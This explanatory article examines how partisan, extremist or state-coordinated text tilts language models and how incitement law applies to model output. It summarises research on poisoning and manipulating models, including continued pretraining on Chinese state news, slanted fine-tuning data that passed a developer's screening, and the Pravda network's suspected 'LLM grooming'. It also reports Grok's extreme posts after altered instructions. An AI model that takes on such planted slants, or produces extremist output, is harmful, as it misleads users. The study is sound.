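# Language Models Trained on Partisan or Extremist Text and the Risk of Incitement

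## What incitement and extremist text are, and how a language model acquires a slant

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Some of the text used to train these models is political, and a model can acquire a slant, which is a tendency to favour one side in answering contested questions. Researchers have measured slants to the left, to the right and towards particular governments. Some people also fear that a slanted model will produce calls to violence in language so ordinary that nobody stops them.

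### Four kinds of text

"Partisan", "extremist", "hateful" and "inciting" name different properties of a text, though people often use them as if each were a stronger word for the one before. The examples below come from an invented country where mainlanders and islanders quarrel over fishing.

| Kind of text | What puts a text in this group | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan text | It argues for one political side. It is lawful, and not in itself extremist. | "Parliament should cut the islanders' quota. Mainland crews have waited long enough." |
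| Extremist text | It promotes or justifies violence, or the denial of basic rights, for an ideological cause. | "The nation will be whole only when islanders no longer have the vote." |
| Hate speech | It attacks or demeans people for who they are. | "Islanders are born liars." |
| Incitement | It urges others to commit violence or another crime. | "Go down to the harbour tonight and burn the islanders' nets." |

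A text can belong to several of these groups at once, or to one without the others. The sentence about the vote contains no insult and doesn't ask anyone to do anything, so software that looks for slurs and threats would probably let it through. The sentence about the nets is incitement even if its writer has no ideology and merely dislikes a competitor. The legal threshold for incitement differs by country.

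Official definitions differ. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* describes hate speech as attacking people, or using pejorative language about them, because of their religion, ethnicity, gender or another part of their identity. It notes that international human rights law has no universal definition of hate speech, and that the term covers more than the incitement prohibited by that law. The UK Government's *New definition of extremism (2024)* defines extremism as advancing an ideology of violence, hatred or intolerance with one of three aims: destroying other people's rights, overturning liberal democracy, or deliberately making it easier for others to do either. It also states that most extremist material is legal, and it exempts lawful debate and protest. Humanists UK, a campaigning charity, welcomed some of the guidance but called parts of it broad, vague and potentially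 arbitrary.

Extremist and partisan text are hard to define partly because neither category has a sharp boundary. Baele and Brace, two scholars of political violence, treat extremism as a worldview built on sharply opposed and fixed group identities. Their paper *AI Extremism* (2024) argues that nobody can say precisely where online extremist communities end and the mainstream begins. The boundary between neutral and partisan text is just as unclear. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) points out that a plain description of a country's tax system needs only a slight change to become an argument that the system is inefficient. When two of the study's annotators judged whether 200 documents supported or opposed various policies, their agreement averaged 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It was 0.89 for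 environmental protection and only 0.48 for financial policy. Anyone who proposes to filter "partisan text" out of a training set has to deal with this level of disagreement between careful readers.

### From the next word to a political opinion

Most English speakers will complete "Mary had a little" with "lamb", and a language model does the same. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, starts with this example. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses a sentence with more than one good ending, "Instead of turning left, she turned", which might continue with "right", "around" or "back". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the large set of numbers that determines its output,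 to make the word that actually came next more probable. The predictions become good after millions of sentences. Some randomness remains when the model writes, so the same question can get different answers.

A little arithmetic shows how an opinion gets in. For each word, the training procedure charges the model a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model had given to the word that actually followed. Suppose that in the training text "The new tax will" continues with "hurt" seven times in ten and with "help" three times in ten. If the model gives "hurt" the probability *p*, its average penalty is

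−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

and this is smallest at *p* = 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in the text, whatever the merits of the tax. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as sound or unsound. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) makes this point about factual errors: the training text carries no true-or-false labels, only examples of fluent language. It holds at least as well for opinions. An editorial and the rebuttal to it enter on the same terms.

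Real models use far more than four preceding words to predict the next one. "Help" may become the more likely continuation if the text begins with a trade union's letterhead, and "hurt" if it begins with a business lobby's. A newly trained model can therefore continue text in a great many political voices, rather than expressing only one opinion. Much of what happens after this training determines which voice a user gets by default.

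### Four places where a slant can enter

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a vast collection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as weeks or months of computation over billions or trillions of examples, which produces a "base model". Developers clean the collection beforehand. OpenAI filters out material such as hate speech, adult content and spam, but a hate speech filter doesn't remove lawful partisan text. Ceron and colleagues sampled four pretraining collections that are open to inspection and classed about 5.4% of the documents as leaning left or right. Each collection had between 1.7 and 2.6 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Across eight policy issues, the balance of opinion in the data correlated with the positions that models took, with a coefficient of 0.88.

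A correlation cannot show that the data caused the positions, but an experiment in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers gave an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and alter, additional pretraining on news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. With as few as 6,400 documents, the altered model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original when the questions were in Chinese.

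Developers next fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. They often call this whole stage post-training. In the simplest version, the model learns to imitate example answers. In another, people or a second AI model compare or rate the model's own answers, and the training procedure rewards the kind they prefer. Either way, somebody's preferences influence the training, through the choice of examples, the instructions to raters or the raters themselves. Developers also use these methods to counter a slant. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits the company rewards in its model, including answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

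Researchers disagree about how much of a slant originates here. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models with the fine-tuned chat versions from the same developers. They described incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of an aircraft, and made each model choose which side had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, the chat version shifted in the direction expected from the developer's home country or region, though with so few pairs this could still be chance (*p* = 0.125). Bladon and Bent also concede that a base model may have a leaning that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Ceron and colleagues asked about domestic policy instead of disputes between states, and found that most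 base models already showed the positions in question. Both results may well be right for the subjects they tested.

Experiments that vary only the fine-tuning text do not agree either. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, and its answers on criminal justice and the environment shifted in the same direction as the training answers. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) reports that fine-tuning changed models' scores on that test, but that the political content of the fine-tuning text made no difference. Because the study covered a limited number of models and a single test, whose scores also changed with the phrasing of the prompt, it is weak evidence that content never matters. It is still a reason not to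 assume that fine-tuning a model on right-wing text will make its answers right-wing.

The third way a model can acquire a slant, without any training, is through its system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. Anthropic uses its own system prompt to ask for balance on political topics, and reports that the wording can substantially change the answers but does not guarantee the result. Businesses that build on Claude may write different instructions to make it reflect their own views, within Anthropic's usage policy. Operators can also introduce a slant by accident, and in 2025 xAI blamed altered instructions for some of the extreme posts by its chatbot Grok.

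The last source of slant is retrieval, in which the system fetches web pages or posts while answering and uses them in its reply. This is now normal for questions about current politics. In tests for Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), two Claude models with web search switched on used it for 92% and 95% of more than 600 questions about the American midterm elections. An even-handed model can give a slanted answer if the pages it finds are slanted. The danger is greatest in a data void, a topic that reliable sources cover so thinly that poor ones dominate the search results.

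A chatbot may give the same slanted answer whichever of these four routes produced it. For someone trying to fix it, the routes differ mainly in whether the slant is in the model's parameters. Pretraining and fine-tuning change the parameters, so every copy of the model has the slant. Instructions and search results don't change them, and an operator can correct either the same day.

### The chain from a slanted model to an act of violence

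For a slanted model to amplify incitement, four things have to happen in turn. Training tilts the model. The tilted model produces inciting text. That text reaches people. Some of those people then change what they think or do. Amplification here means an increase in how much inciting speech there is, how many people it reaches or how strongly it moves them, and one can write the last three links as a product:

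people moved = inciting texts × readers per text × share of readers who change.

If 1,000 texts each reached 50 readers and moved one reader in 100,000, to use invented numbers, the expected total would be half a person. Doubling the number of texts would raise the total to one, and then halving the readership would bring it back to a half. If any factor were zero, the total would be zero. This calculation is too simple to be a model of radicalisation, since readers differ enormously and repeated exposure may count for more than a single text. But it shows why we can't conclude much about the total from a large change in one factor until somebody has measured the others.

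Each link therefore needs its own evidence. The experiments with economics answers and with Chinese state media bear on the first link, but they involve no readers. For the second, an early result comes from a survey by Baele, Naserian and Katz, described in a guide for practitioners from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. They fine-tuned a language model on extremist material and asked academics who had published on the language of Islamic State to sort the group's paragraphs from unrelated text. The academics attributed 87% of the fake paragraphs to the group, and 86% of the genuine ones. The model also produced a lot of junk, a limitation of models at that time. Fooling experts about authorship does not show that the text would reach or persuade sympathisers.

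Each link can also hold without the others. A model without a slant may produce inciting text if someone makes a suitable request, and a model with a strong slant on taxation may never produce any. At every step, what matters is the increase over what would have happened anyway, so a propagandist who generates the same ten posts they used to write by hand has not added to the amount of propaganda. CREST's main concern is that fewer people can now produce far more propaganda in less time.

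### Two senses of "cover"

The fear that incitement will spread "under the cover of ordinary opinion" runs together two separate problems, one at each end of the model.

Measured partisan prose may pass as harmless training data. Graham and colleagues tested this with economics answers that were dry, academic and factually defensible, and that mentioned no parties or politicians. The data passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning material. After GPT-4.1 was trained on the left-leaning set, its score on a scale of extremity from 0 to 1 rose from 0.11 to 0.37 when it was asked leading questions about hard-left views. Such screening looks for objectionable items, so it can miss a slant that comes from the selection of items that are each acceptable.

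Inciting text in a model's output may pass as ordinary opinion. The same experiment produced something close to an example. Asked to make the strongest case for violent revolution, the left-trained model replied in an academic tone that real redistribution usually depends on violence or a credible threat of it. A filter tuned to slurs and threats would have little to flag in that sentence. However, the question had invited the argument, and the answer urged nobody to act. The answer is extremist text by the definition above because it justifies violence for a cause, but it is not incitement.

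Judging many such cases would require context, which a model's output often lacks. The UK Government tells officials assessing possible extremism to look first for the intention behind the behaviour and then, if that is unclear, for a pattern. A paragraph from a chatbot shows neither, so officials have to look for the intention of whoever trained the model, wrote its instructions, asked the question or posted the reply. The same calm paragraph could have come from a recruiter or from a student preparing for a debate.

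## Deciding whether a text is incitement

When courts decide whether a text is incitement, they usually consider its words along with who published it, who received it, what the publisher wanted and how soon violence might follow. Legal systems differ over which of these facts a prosecutor must prove, so a writer may be imprisoned in England for a post that the US Constitution would protect.

### The American test

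The strictest test in common use comes from a court case about a Ku Klux Klan rally on an Ohio farm. A Klan leader invited a Cincinnati television reporter, who came with a cameraman and filmed hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. Only the participants and the journalists were there. The leader said in a speech that revenge was possible if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court continued to suppress white people, and he announced a march on Congress for the Fourth of July. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 statute against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison.

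In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court reversed a conviction under an Ohio statute. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. Lawyers usually break this test down into intent, imminence and likelihood, and a prosecutor must prove all three. The Ohio statute failed because it did not distinguish advocacy from this kind of incitement. Quoting an earlier decision, the Court contrasted the abstract teaching that violence is morally necessary with "preparing a group for violent action".

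Imminence is the hardest part of the incitement test to satisfy. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of an anti-war demonstrator who had said, while police were clearing a street, that the crowd would take it later. The Court held that, at worst, he was advocating illegal action at some indefinite future time. A text that strangers read days after it was written will seldom meet this standard. Americans may therefore legally publish most extremist text, although separate rules apply to threats and to soliciting a particular crime.

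### Encouraging terrorism in British and EU law

European lawmakers chose a lower threshold, at least for terrorism. A 2005 Council of Europe convention requires its parties to criminalise "public provocation to commit a terrorist offence". According to the explanatory notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006*, the United Kingdom complied with the convention by creating an offence of encouraging terrorism.

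Section 1 of the *Terrorism Act 2006* makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as encouraging members of the public, directly or indirectly, to commit, prepare or instigate terrorism. The publisher must intend this effect or be reckless about it. Recklessness roughly means knowing of the risk and unreasonably taking it. Indirect encouragement includes glorifying past or future terrorism, if readers could reasonably infer that they should copy it in present circumstances. Publishing the statement can be an offence even if it encourages no one. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

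The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Explanation of offence* (2026) gives examples of encouragement and glorification. Telling a mosque congregation that armed jihad is compulsory can be encouragement even if the speaker names no particular attack. Circulating a picture of the man who murdered Muslims in Christchurch and calling him a hero is glorification. Someone accused of recklessness has a defence if the statement neither expressed their views nor had their endorsement, and this was clear in the circumstances. The reviewer knows of no reported case in which that defence has arisen. The offence is now under review, and the reviewer's *Terms of Reference* (2026) include how it can and should operate online.

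The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2017/541* (2017), which binds every member state except Ireland and Denmark, requires prosecutors to prove more. Under Article 5, the publisher must intend to incite a terrorist offence, so recklessness is not enough, and the message must create a danger that someone may commit one. An attack does not have to follow. Glorification still counts as indirectly advocating terrorism. When assessing the danger, courts should consider the author, the addressee and the context, as well as how significant and credible the danger is. The preamble also excludes "radical, polemic or controversial views" on sensitive political questions from the offence, which protects even heated partisan text.

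National courts have considerable freedom to decide how much danger is enough. The Council of Europe's *Thematic Assessment Report on the Implementation of Article 5* (2025) compares 27 states that apply the parallel article in its own convention. Some, including Armenia, Denmark, Latvia, Poland and Portugal, require no proof of a causal link between the message and the danger. Finland, Germany, Hungary, Slovakia and Switzerland require a showing that an offence was likely to result. None of the 27 requires the danger to be tangible and imminent, the element that decides most American cases.

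### Section 130 of the German criminal code

Germany's best-known provision covers hostility towards groups, whether or not terrorism is involved. *Incitement*, a University of Nottingham collection of criminal statutes, gives an English translation. Section 130(1) applies to anyone who incites hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group or a section of the population, calls for violent or arbitrary measures against them, or assaults their human dignity by insulting or defaming them. The speaker must do this in a manner capable of disturbing the public peace, and the penalty is three months to five years in prison. A text can meet these conditions without urging anyone to do anything, so section 130 covers some hate speech as well as incitement in the narrower sense. Publicly inciting a crime is a separate offence under section 111.

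A dispute in 2026 concerned text whose hostile meaning is implicit. The *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Strafbewehrung der Leugnung des Existenzrechts des Staates Israel* (2026), a bill from the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, argues that section 111 requires a call for a sufficiently specific act and that section 130(1) protects only groups within Germany's own population. Someone who denies Israel's right to exist may therefore escape both, even if the underlying message is hostility to Jews. The bill calls this *Umwegkommunikation*, or communication by detour. It would punish such denial, and calls to eliminate Israel, when the statement is apt to promote readiness for antisemitic violence or arbitrary measures. A court would judge this in the abstract, without needing evidence that the statement had made anyone readier. Criticism of Israeli governments and proposals for a peaceful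 single state would remain lawful.

The federal government supports the bill's purpose but sees a considerable constitutional risk in its wording, and points out that existing offences already cover some of these cases. Any attempt to criminalise coded meaning faces the same difficulty, because the further a court goes beyond the words, the more it relies on an interpretation that the speaker could sincerely reject.

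### Incitement to genocide and the Rwandan Media case

International law makes it a crime to incite others "directly and publicly" to commit genocide, which means acts intended to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. The inciter must share that intent. The crime is complete once the inciter makes the appeal, even if nobody acts on it.

The leading judgment concerns Rwanda, where extremists from the Hutu majority organised the killing of the Tutsi minority in 1994. Ferdinand Nahimana and Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza founded the radio station RTLM, and Hassan Ngeze edited the newspaper *Kangura*. In 2003 the international tribunal for Rwanda convicted all three of incitement to genocide, among other crimes. In *The Prosecutor v. Nahimana et al*, the Open Society Justice Initiative, a legal organisation that intervened in the appeal, criticises the trial judges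 for blurring the distinction between hate speech and international crimes.

In 2007 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber sharpened that distinction, holding that hate speech, however vile, is not direct incitement to genocide unless it calls for genocidal acts. A coded phrase can be direct if its intended audience understands it, even if outsiders would find it ambiguous. But if the phrase remains ambiguous even in its context, the court must acquit. The Chamber found that the radio station RTLM's broadcasts between January and 6 April 1994 had stirred up ethnic hatred, but that the evidence did not establish that they incited genocide. It found that some broadcasts after 6 April, when the mass killing began, did incite genocide. The Chamber overturned several convictions and upheld others. The International Crimes Database's *Ferdinand Nahimana, Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, Hassan Ngeze v. The Prosecutor*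 gives the final sentences as 30 years for Nahimana, 32 for Barayagwiza and 35 for Ngeze.

### The Rabat Plan and dangerous speech

Two further frameworks help people weigh circumstances that the criminal statutes mention only loosely. One, the UN human rights office's Rabat Plan of Action (2012), interprets a treaty rule requiring states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. It sets a high threshold for criminal punishment and gives six factors for deciding whether a statement meets it.

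| Rabat factor | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Context | Social and political conditions at the time, such as recent violence between the groups |
| Speaker | The speaker's position and standing with this audience |
| Intent | Whether the speaker meant to incite; negligence and recklessness are not enough |
| Content and form | How direct and provocative the words are, and in what style |
| Extent | How public the statement is, how often it appears and how many people it can reach |
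| Likelihood, including imminence | Whether there was a reasonable probability of action against the target group |

Of the factors in the Rabat Plan, extent adds most to the tests above. British law requires an audience drawn from the public, but a post with 30 readers and one with three million both meet that requirement. The Plan also distinguishes between speech that deserves criminal punishment, speech that may justify a civil penalty, and speech that is lawful but still worrying. It requires intent, which conflicts with section 1 of the British Act, where recklessness is enough.

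Susan Benesch, a human rights lawyer, designed her dangerous speech framework to prevent violence rather than to punish speakers. She defines dangerous speech as any expression that can increase the risk that its audience will condone or commit violence against members of another group. An analyst considers five things: the message, the audience, the historical and social context, the speaker and the medium. Intent is not one of the five, so a frightened villager who passes on a false rumour of an impending massacre can be spreading dangerous speech in good faith. Benesch calls one version of that rumour "accusation in a mirror", in which a speaker attributes to the other group the violence that the speaker's own side might commit. Such a message may consist only of a factual claim, with no insult or instruction.

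The framework has no rule for combining its five elements, so two careful analysts can agree about each one and still disagree about whether the text is dangerous. This weakness is tolerable if their judgment leads to a warning or a rebuttal, but not if it leads to a prison sentence.

### One post in four settings

In the invented country where mainlanders and islanders quarrel over fishing, the islanders are an ethnic minority. A retired mainland skipper with 300 followers writes a public post praising the men who burned an island ferry forty years ago, killing passengers, to force the government to cut the islanders' quota. He calls them the last brave men on the coast and adds that the islanders have once again left mainland crews no choice. He posts this in January, when the boats are laid up. He hopes that somebody will follow the men's example some day.

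Each of the next three settings changes one fact from the first. In the second, the head of the fishermen's union, whose strike calls the crews have always obeyed, posts the same words. In the third, the skipper sends them privately to eight former crewmates who have been discussing an attack. In the fourth, he posts them publicly on an evening when dozens of his followers are standing on the quay with petrol and a ferry is about to dock. The verdicts below assume that each law applies in this country. They are interpretations of the tests, and a court could disagree with several of them.

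| Test | Skipper, public post, January | Union leader posts it | Private message to eight crewmates | Posted as the ferry docks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Brandenburg* | No | No | No | Possibly |
| UK, section 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Germany, section 130(1) | Arguable | Arguable | Probably not | Probably |
| EU, Article 5 | Doubtful | Probably | Probably not | Probably |
| Incitement to genocide | No | No | No | No |
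| Rabat Plan | No | Borderline | No | Probably |
| Dangerous speech | Some risk | High risk | High risk | High risk |

Under British law, only a change of audience alters the verdict. Burning an occupied ferry to put pressure on a government is terrorism, the post glorifies it, and the remark about having no choice connects it to the present. It is no defence that the skipper is little known. A message to eight friends, however, is not a publication to the public, although the ordinary law on encouraging crime might still apply. Under American law, the verdict changes only with the timing. Even on the quay, a prosecutor would have to prove that the skipper meant his readers to act that evening, which he could plausibly deny because he wrote only about an old attack.

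Whether Article 5 applies depends on danger, which is hard to show for a little-known pensioner in January and much easier to show for a leader whom the crews obey. The private message is the least certain entry in that row. Finland and France exclude messages to a limited number of people, at least for indirect provocation. The Council of Europe reports that Latvia and the Netherlands may cover messages to a closed group that has already engaged in terrorism. In Germany, praise for an old arson is not plainly a call for violent measures, so a prosecutor might prefer section 140, which covers public approval of certain serious crimes.

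Whatever the speaker, audience or date, the post would be incitement to genocide only if it were worded as a call to destroy the islanders as a group, either explicitly or in a phrase that local readers understood that way.

The legal tests can understate how dangerous a text is. The private message meets fewer of them than any of the other three versions, but it goes to the people most likely to burn a ferry. Platform safety staff who remove only what these laws forbid would not remove it.

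### When a model wrote the text

If the skipper asks a chatbot to draft his post and then publishes it, these verdicts stay the same, because he still chose the words and had the same purpose. Deciding whether a text is incitement becomes difficult when nobody read it before it went out.

Every criminal test above requires a state of mind, and a court would have to find it in the people behind the model. Suppose an operator runs an automated account that posts the praise for the ferry burners unprompted. The American requirement that speech be "directed to" lawless action would not be met unless the operator had built the account for that purpose. An operator who knew that the account produced such posts and let it continue could meet the British test of recklessness. The European Union allows courts to infer intention from objective circumstances, which here might include the system prompt,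 the choice of fine-tuning text and the operator's response to earlier complaints.

The speaker factor also covers two roles, the person whose intent matters and the person readers believe they are hearing. The skipper fills both when he writes under his own name. But an automated account can pose as a mainland fisherman who does not exist, while its operator lives abroad and has no standing with anyone on the coast. An analyst should then assess the operator's intent and the invented fisherman's influence. In some states, including Germany and Slovakia, reposting counts as incitement only if the reposter presents the message as their own, so sharing a chatbot's answer to expose it would not count there.

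Chatbots also give each reader a different text. Section 1 requires a court to consider "the contents of the statement as a whole", which assumes that there is one statement. A chatbot's reply to one user resembles the private message in the third setting, and may not count as public even if ten thousand other people receive something similar that day. Each reply would also score close to zero on the Rabat Plan's measure of extent, however many people the replies reached in total.

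The reasonable-person test also causes problems when a model adapts its replies to one reader. Until 2019, section 1 depended on how members of the actual audience were likely to understand a statement. Parliament then replaced them with a reasonable person. A reply that builds on grievances a user confided earlier might look harmless to a reasonable person and still be a clear encouragement to the user. The Appeals Chamber's approach in the Media case suits such a reply better because it starts from what the intended audience understood, but applying it requires access to the earlier conversation.

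A single reply is also poor evidence about the system that produced it. Suppose that 2% of a chatbot's answers on the fishing dispute would count as incitement if someone published them. A reviewer who reads 50 answers drawn at random has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of finding none. A screenshot of one shocking answer can make the system look worse than it is, because it does not show how many attempts it took or what the user asked for. A reviewer applying any of these tests to model output needs the user's request, the operator's instructions, the preceding conversation and a record of where the text went, as well as enough other replies to show whether the one under review was typical.

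## How pretraining data tilts a model

A government can influence a language model that it neither owns nor regulates, because developers collect pretraining text from the web, where governments publish a great deal. Waight and colleagues, whose experiment with Chinese state news came up earlier, followed this influence from newspaper to chatbot in six linked studies, published in *Nature* in May 2026. Five concern China, where the researchers could trace the government's own wording, and the sixth covers 37 other countries.

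### Chinese state text in training collections

Government text is hard to recognise once other websites have copied it. The researchers therefore started with two sets of articles of known origin: 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They call this material "state-coordinated media".

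They compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text with about 190 million Chinese documents, and counted a match when two documents shared many five-word sequences. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times as many as CulturaX contains from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site.

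The overall percentage understates how much this text could affect political answers. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or institutions, between 3.28% and 23.98% matched, while documents about football and the weather matched at close to the average rate. For an answer about a Party congress, the mix of text about Party congresses matters more than the mix in the whole collection. Repeated wording adds to the effect. Suppose 24 of every 100 documents on a topic share one official wording, and the other 76 are spread evenly over 20 different wordings. Each of those 20 appears in about four documents, so a model that has learned these proportions will produce the official wording about six times as often as any of the others.

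Commercial developers rarely disclose their training data, so the researchers looked for traces of it in the models. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of each, and counted near-exact completions. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The training data therefore very probably included the official phrases. Memorisation is not evidence of a tilt, though, because a model that can complete a slogan might still criticise it if asked.

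### Adding state news to an open model

The ideal experiment would train two large commercial models from scratch, with the state's text included in the training data of only one. That would cost far too much, so the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news and another on state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, matched to the scripted articles by topic and date. They trained a third on general Chinese web text without any of the state-coordinated documents. They then gave all versions and the original model the same English fine-tuning so that the models could answer questions.

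For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the original model's and chose the one more favourable to the Chinese government. If the extra text had no effect, GPT-4o would choose each version's answers about half the time. It chose all three versions' answers more often, so part of the shift came simply from training on more Chinese text. Scripted news had the largest effect, with GPT-4o choosing that version's answers nearly 80% of the time after 6,400 documents.

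By 64,000 training documents, the versions differed clearly. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on general web text both said it is, while the version trained on scripted news called China a democratic country. The effect also carried over to questions in other languages, most strongly in Japanese and more weakly in Korean, consistent with how much written vocabulary each shares with Chinese.

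A win rate measures how often an answer became more favourable, not by how much. A model that added one flattering adjective to every answer would win every comparison. The experiment also gave the state's text an advantage it wouldn't have in a commercial model, because Llama was trained on it last and models tend to retain recent training examples better than early ones. The 80% figure is therefore good evidence that scripted news can tilt a model, but it doesn't measure how far such news has tilted ChatGPT.

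### Asking the same question in two languages

If state media influence commercial models, the influence should be stronger in the language of those media. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers to hide their original language. Nine research assistants chose which answer in each pair was more favourable to the country or leader in question. For questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese-language version 75.3% of the time. For other questions, they did so 52.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

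A larger audit, with AI models as judges, found the same pattern in four commercial models. The more capable model from each company had the stronger tilt: the judge chose the Chinese answer 88.2% of the time for Claude Opus against 68.8% for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0% for GPT-4o against 72.6% for GPT-3.5. Several models were also more favorable to Russia and North Korea when they answered in Chinese. The tilt remained in a second comparison that used questions real people had typed, 822 from a log of ChatGPT conversations and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites.

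For the comparison across countries, the researchers chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language, so that the country's media could plausibly dominate the available text. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' index of press freedom. The less free the press, the more the answers in the national language favoured the government relative to the English ones. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the national language were similar to the English ones or slightly more critical. The trend did not appear when the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same languages, so it isn't explained by answers in certain languages being more positive in general.

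Only the experiment with Llama directly tests whether state text changes a model's answers. The Chinese-English audits are also experiments, but they vary the language of the question.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in CulturaX | State-coordinated text is common in an open training collection | Whether the text affects answers |
| Memorised phrases | Commercial models very probably trained on such text | Whether they adopted its opinions |
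| Extra pretraining of Llama 2 | Causal: scripted news made this model's answers more favourable | How large the effect is in ordinary commercial training |
| Chinese-English audits | Causal for the language of the question, correlational for state media | Whether Chinese text that owes nothing to the state is also kinder to China |
| 37 countries | Correlational | Whether some other difference between free and unfree countries explains the trend |

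Waight and colleagues accept that each result has other possible explanations, but argue that only state control of the media explains them all. That is a reasonable inference about the direction of the effect, but these six studies are not enough to determine its size in a commercial model.

The commercial audits ran between late 2023 and early 2025, on models that developers have since replaced. Solomon Messing, one of the seven authors, later repeated the main tests on newer, more capable ones. Every model still gave more pro-government answers about China in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed the state's phrases much more often than the old ones had. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese developer is subject to China's rules on training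 data, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Chinese government probably wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and may have influenced foreign chatbots only by accident. The Pravda network looks like a deliberate attempt to influence them. Its roughly 150 websites republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites averaged only 955 visitors a month. The non-profit suspected that the articles were meant for AI systems, and called the tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming".

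For *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, in words that assumed the claim was true, and in words meant to elicit misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the false claim, 48.22% refuted it, and the rest did neither. The 33.55% figure made the network famous.

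Seven months later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, reported a much lower figure. They put 13 yes-or-no questions to four chatbots, from Manchester and from Bern, and repeated each several times to allow for randomness. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Nearly all of those 34 came from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four used the link to support the claim. The links appeared only when the question was narrow and obscure, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and not when it was broad, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine.

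From this pattern, Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the cause was data voids, where a search finds little except Pravda, and not grooming.

Much of the gap between 33% and 5% comes from differences in method. Two-thirds of NewsGuard's questions either assumed the false claim was true or tried to get the model to produce it, while the later study asked whether each claim was true. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a warning to be careful. Neither figure is an estimate of how often ordinary users come across Russian propaganda, and the 5% comes from 13 English questions on a single day.

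Two audits from late 2026 show how the choice of questions affects the results. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) examine nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models to 6,000 questions, which software generated from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports on Ukraine. Fewer than 10% of the answers to the propaganda-based questions agreed with Kremlin narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. GDI, an organisation that monitors disinformation, chose only topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated the contested claim in about 70% of answers. When the models repeated a claim, Mistral presented it as true 48% of the time and Claude 28%.

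These results are consistent if chatbots are fairly reliable on well-covered subjects and poor on those with little or no coverage. But the results do not rule out deliberate manipulation, because anyone who invents an event also creates a data void and is the first to fill it. GDI's example is a village that Russia had supposedly captured. No mainstream outlet reported the capture because, according to GDI, it hadn't happened. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the Pravda network translates everything in bulk and does not seem to target obscure topics. That is a fair description of the network, but other campaigns could work differently.

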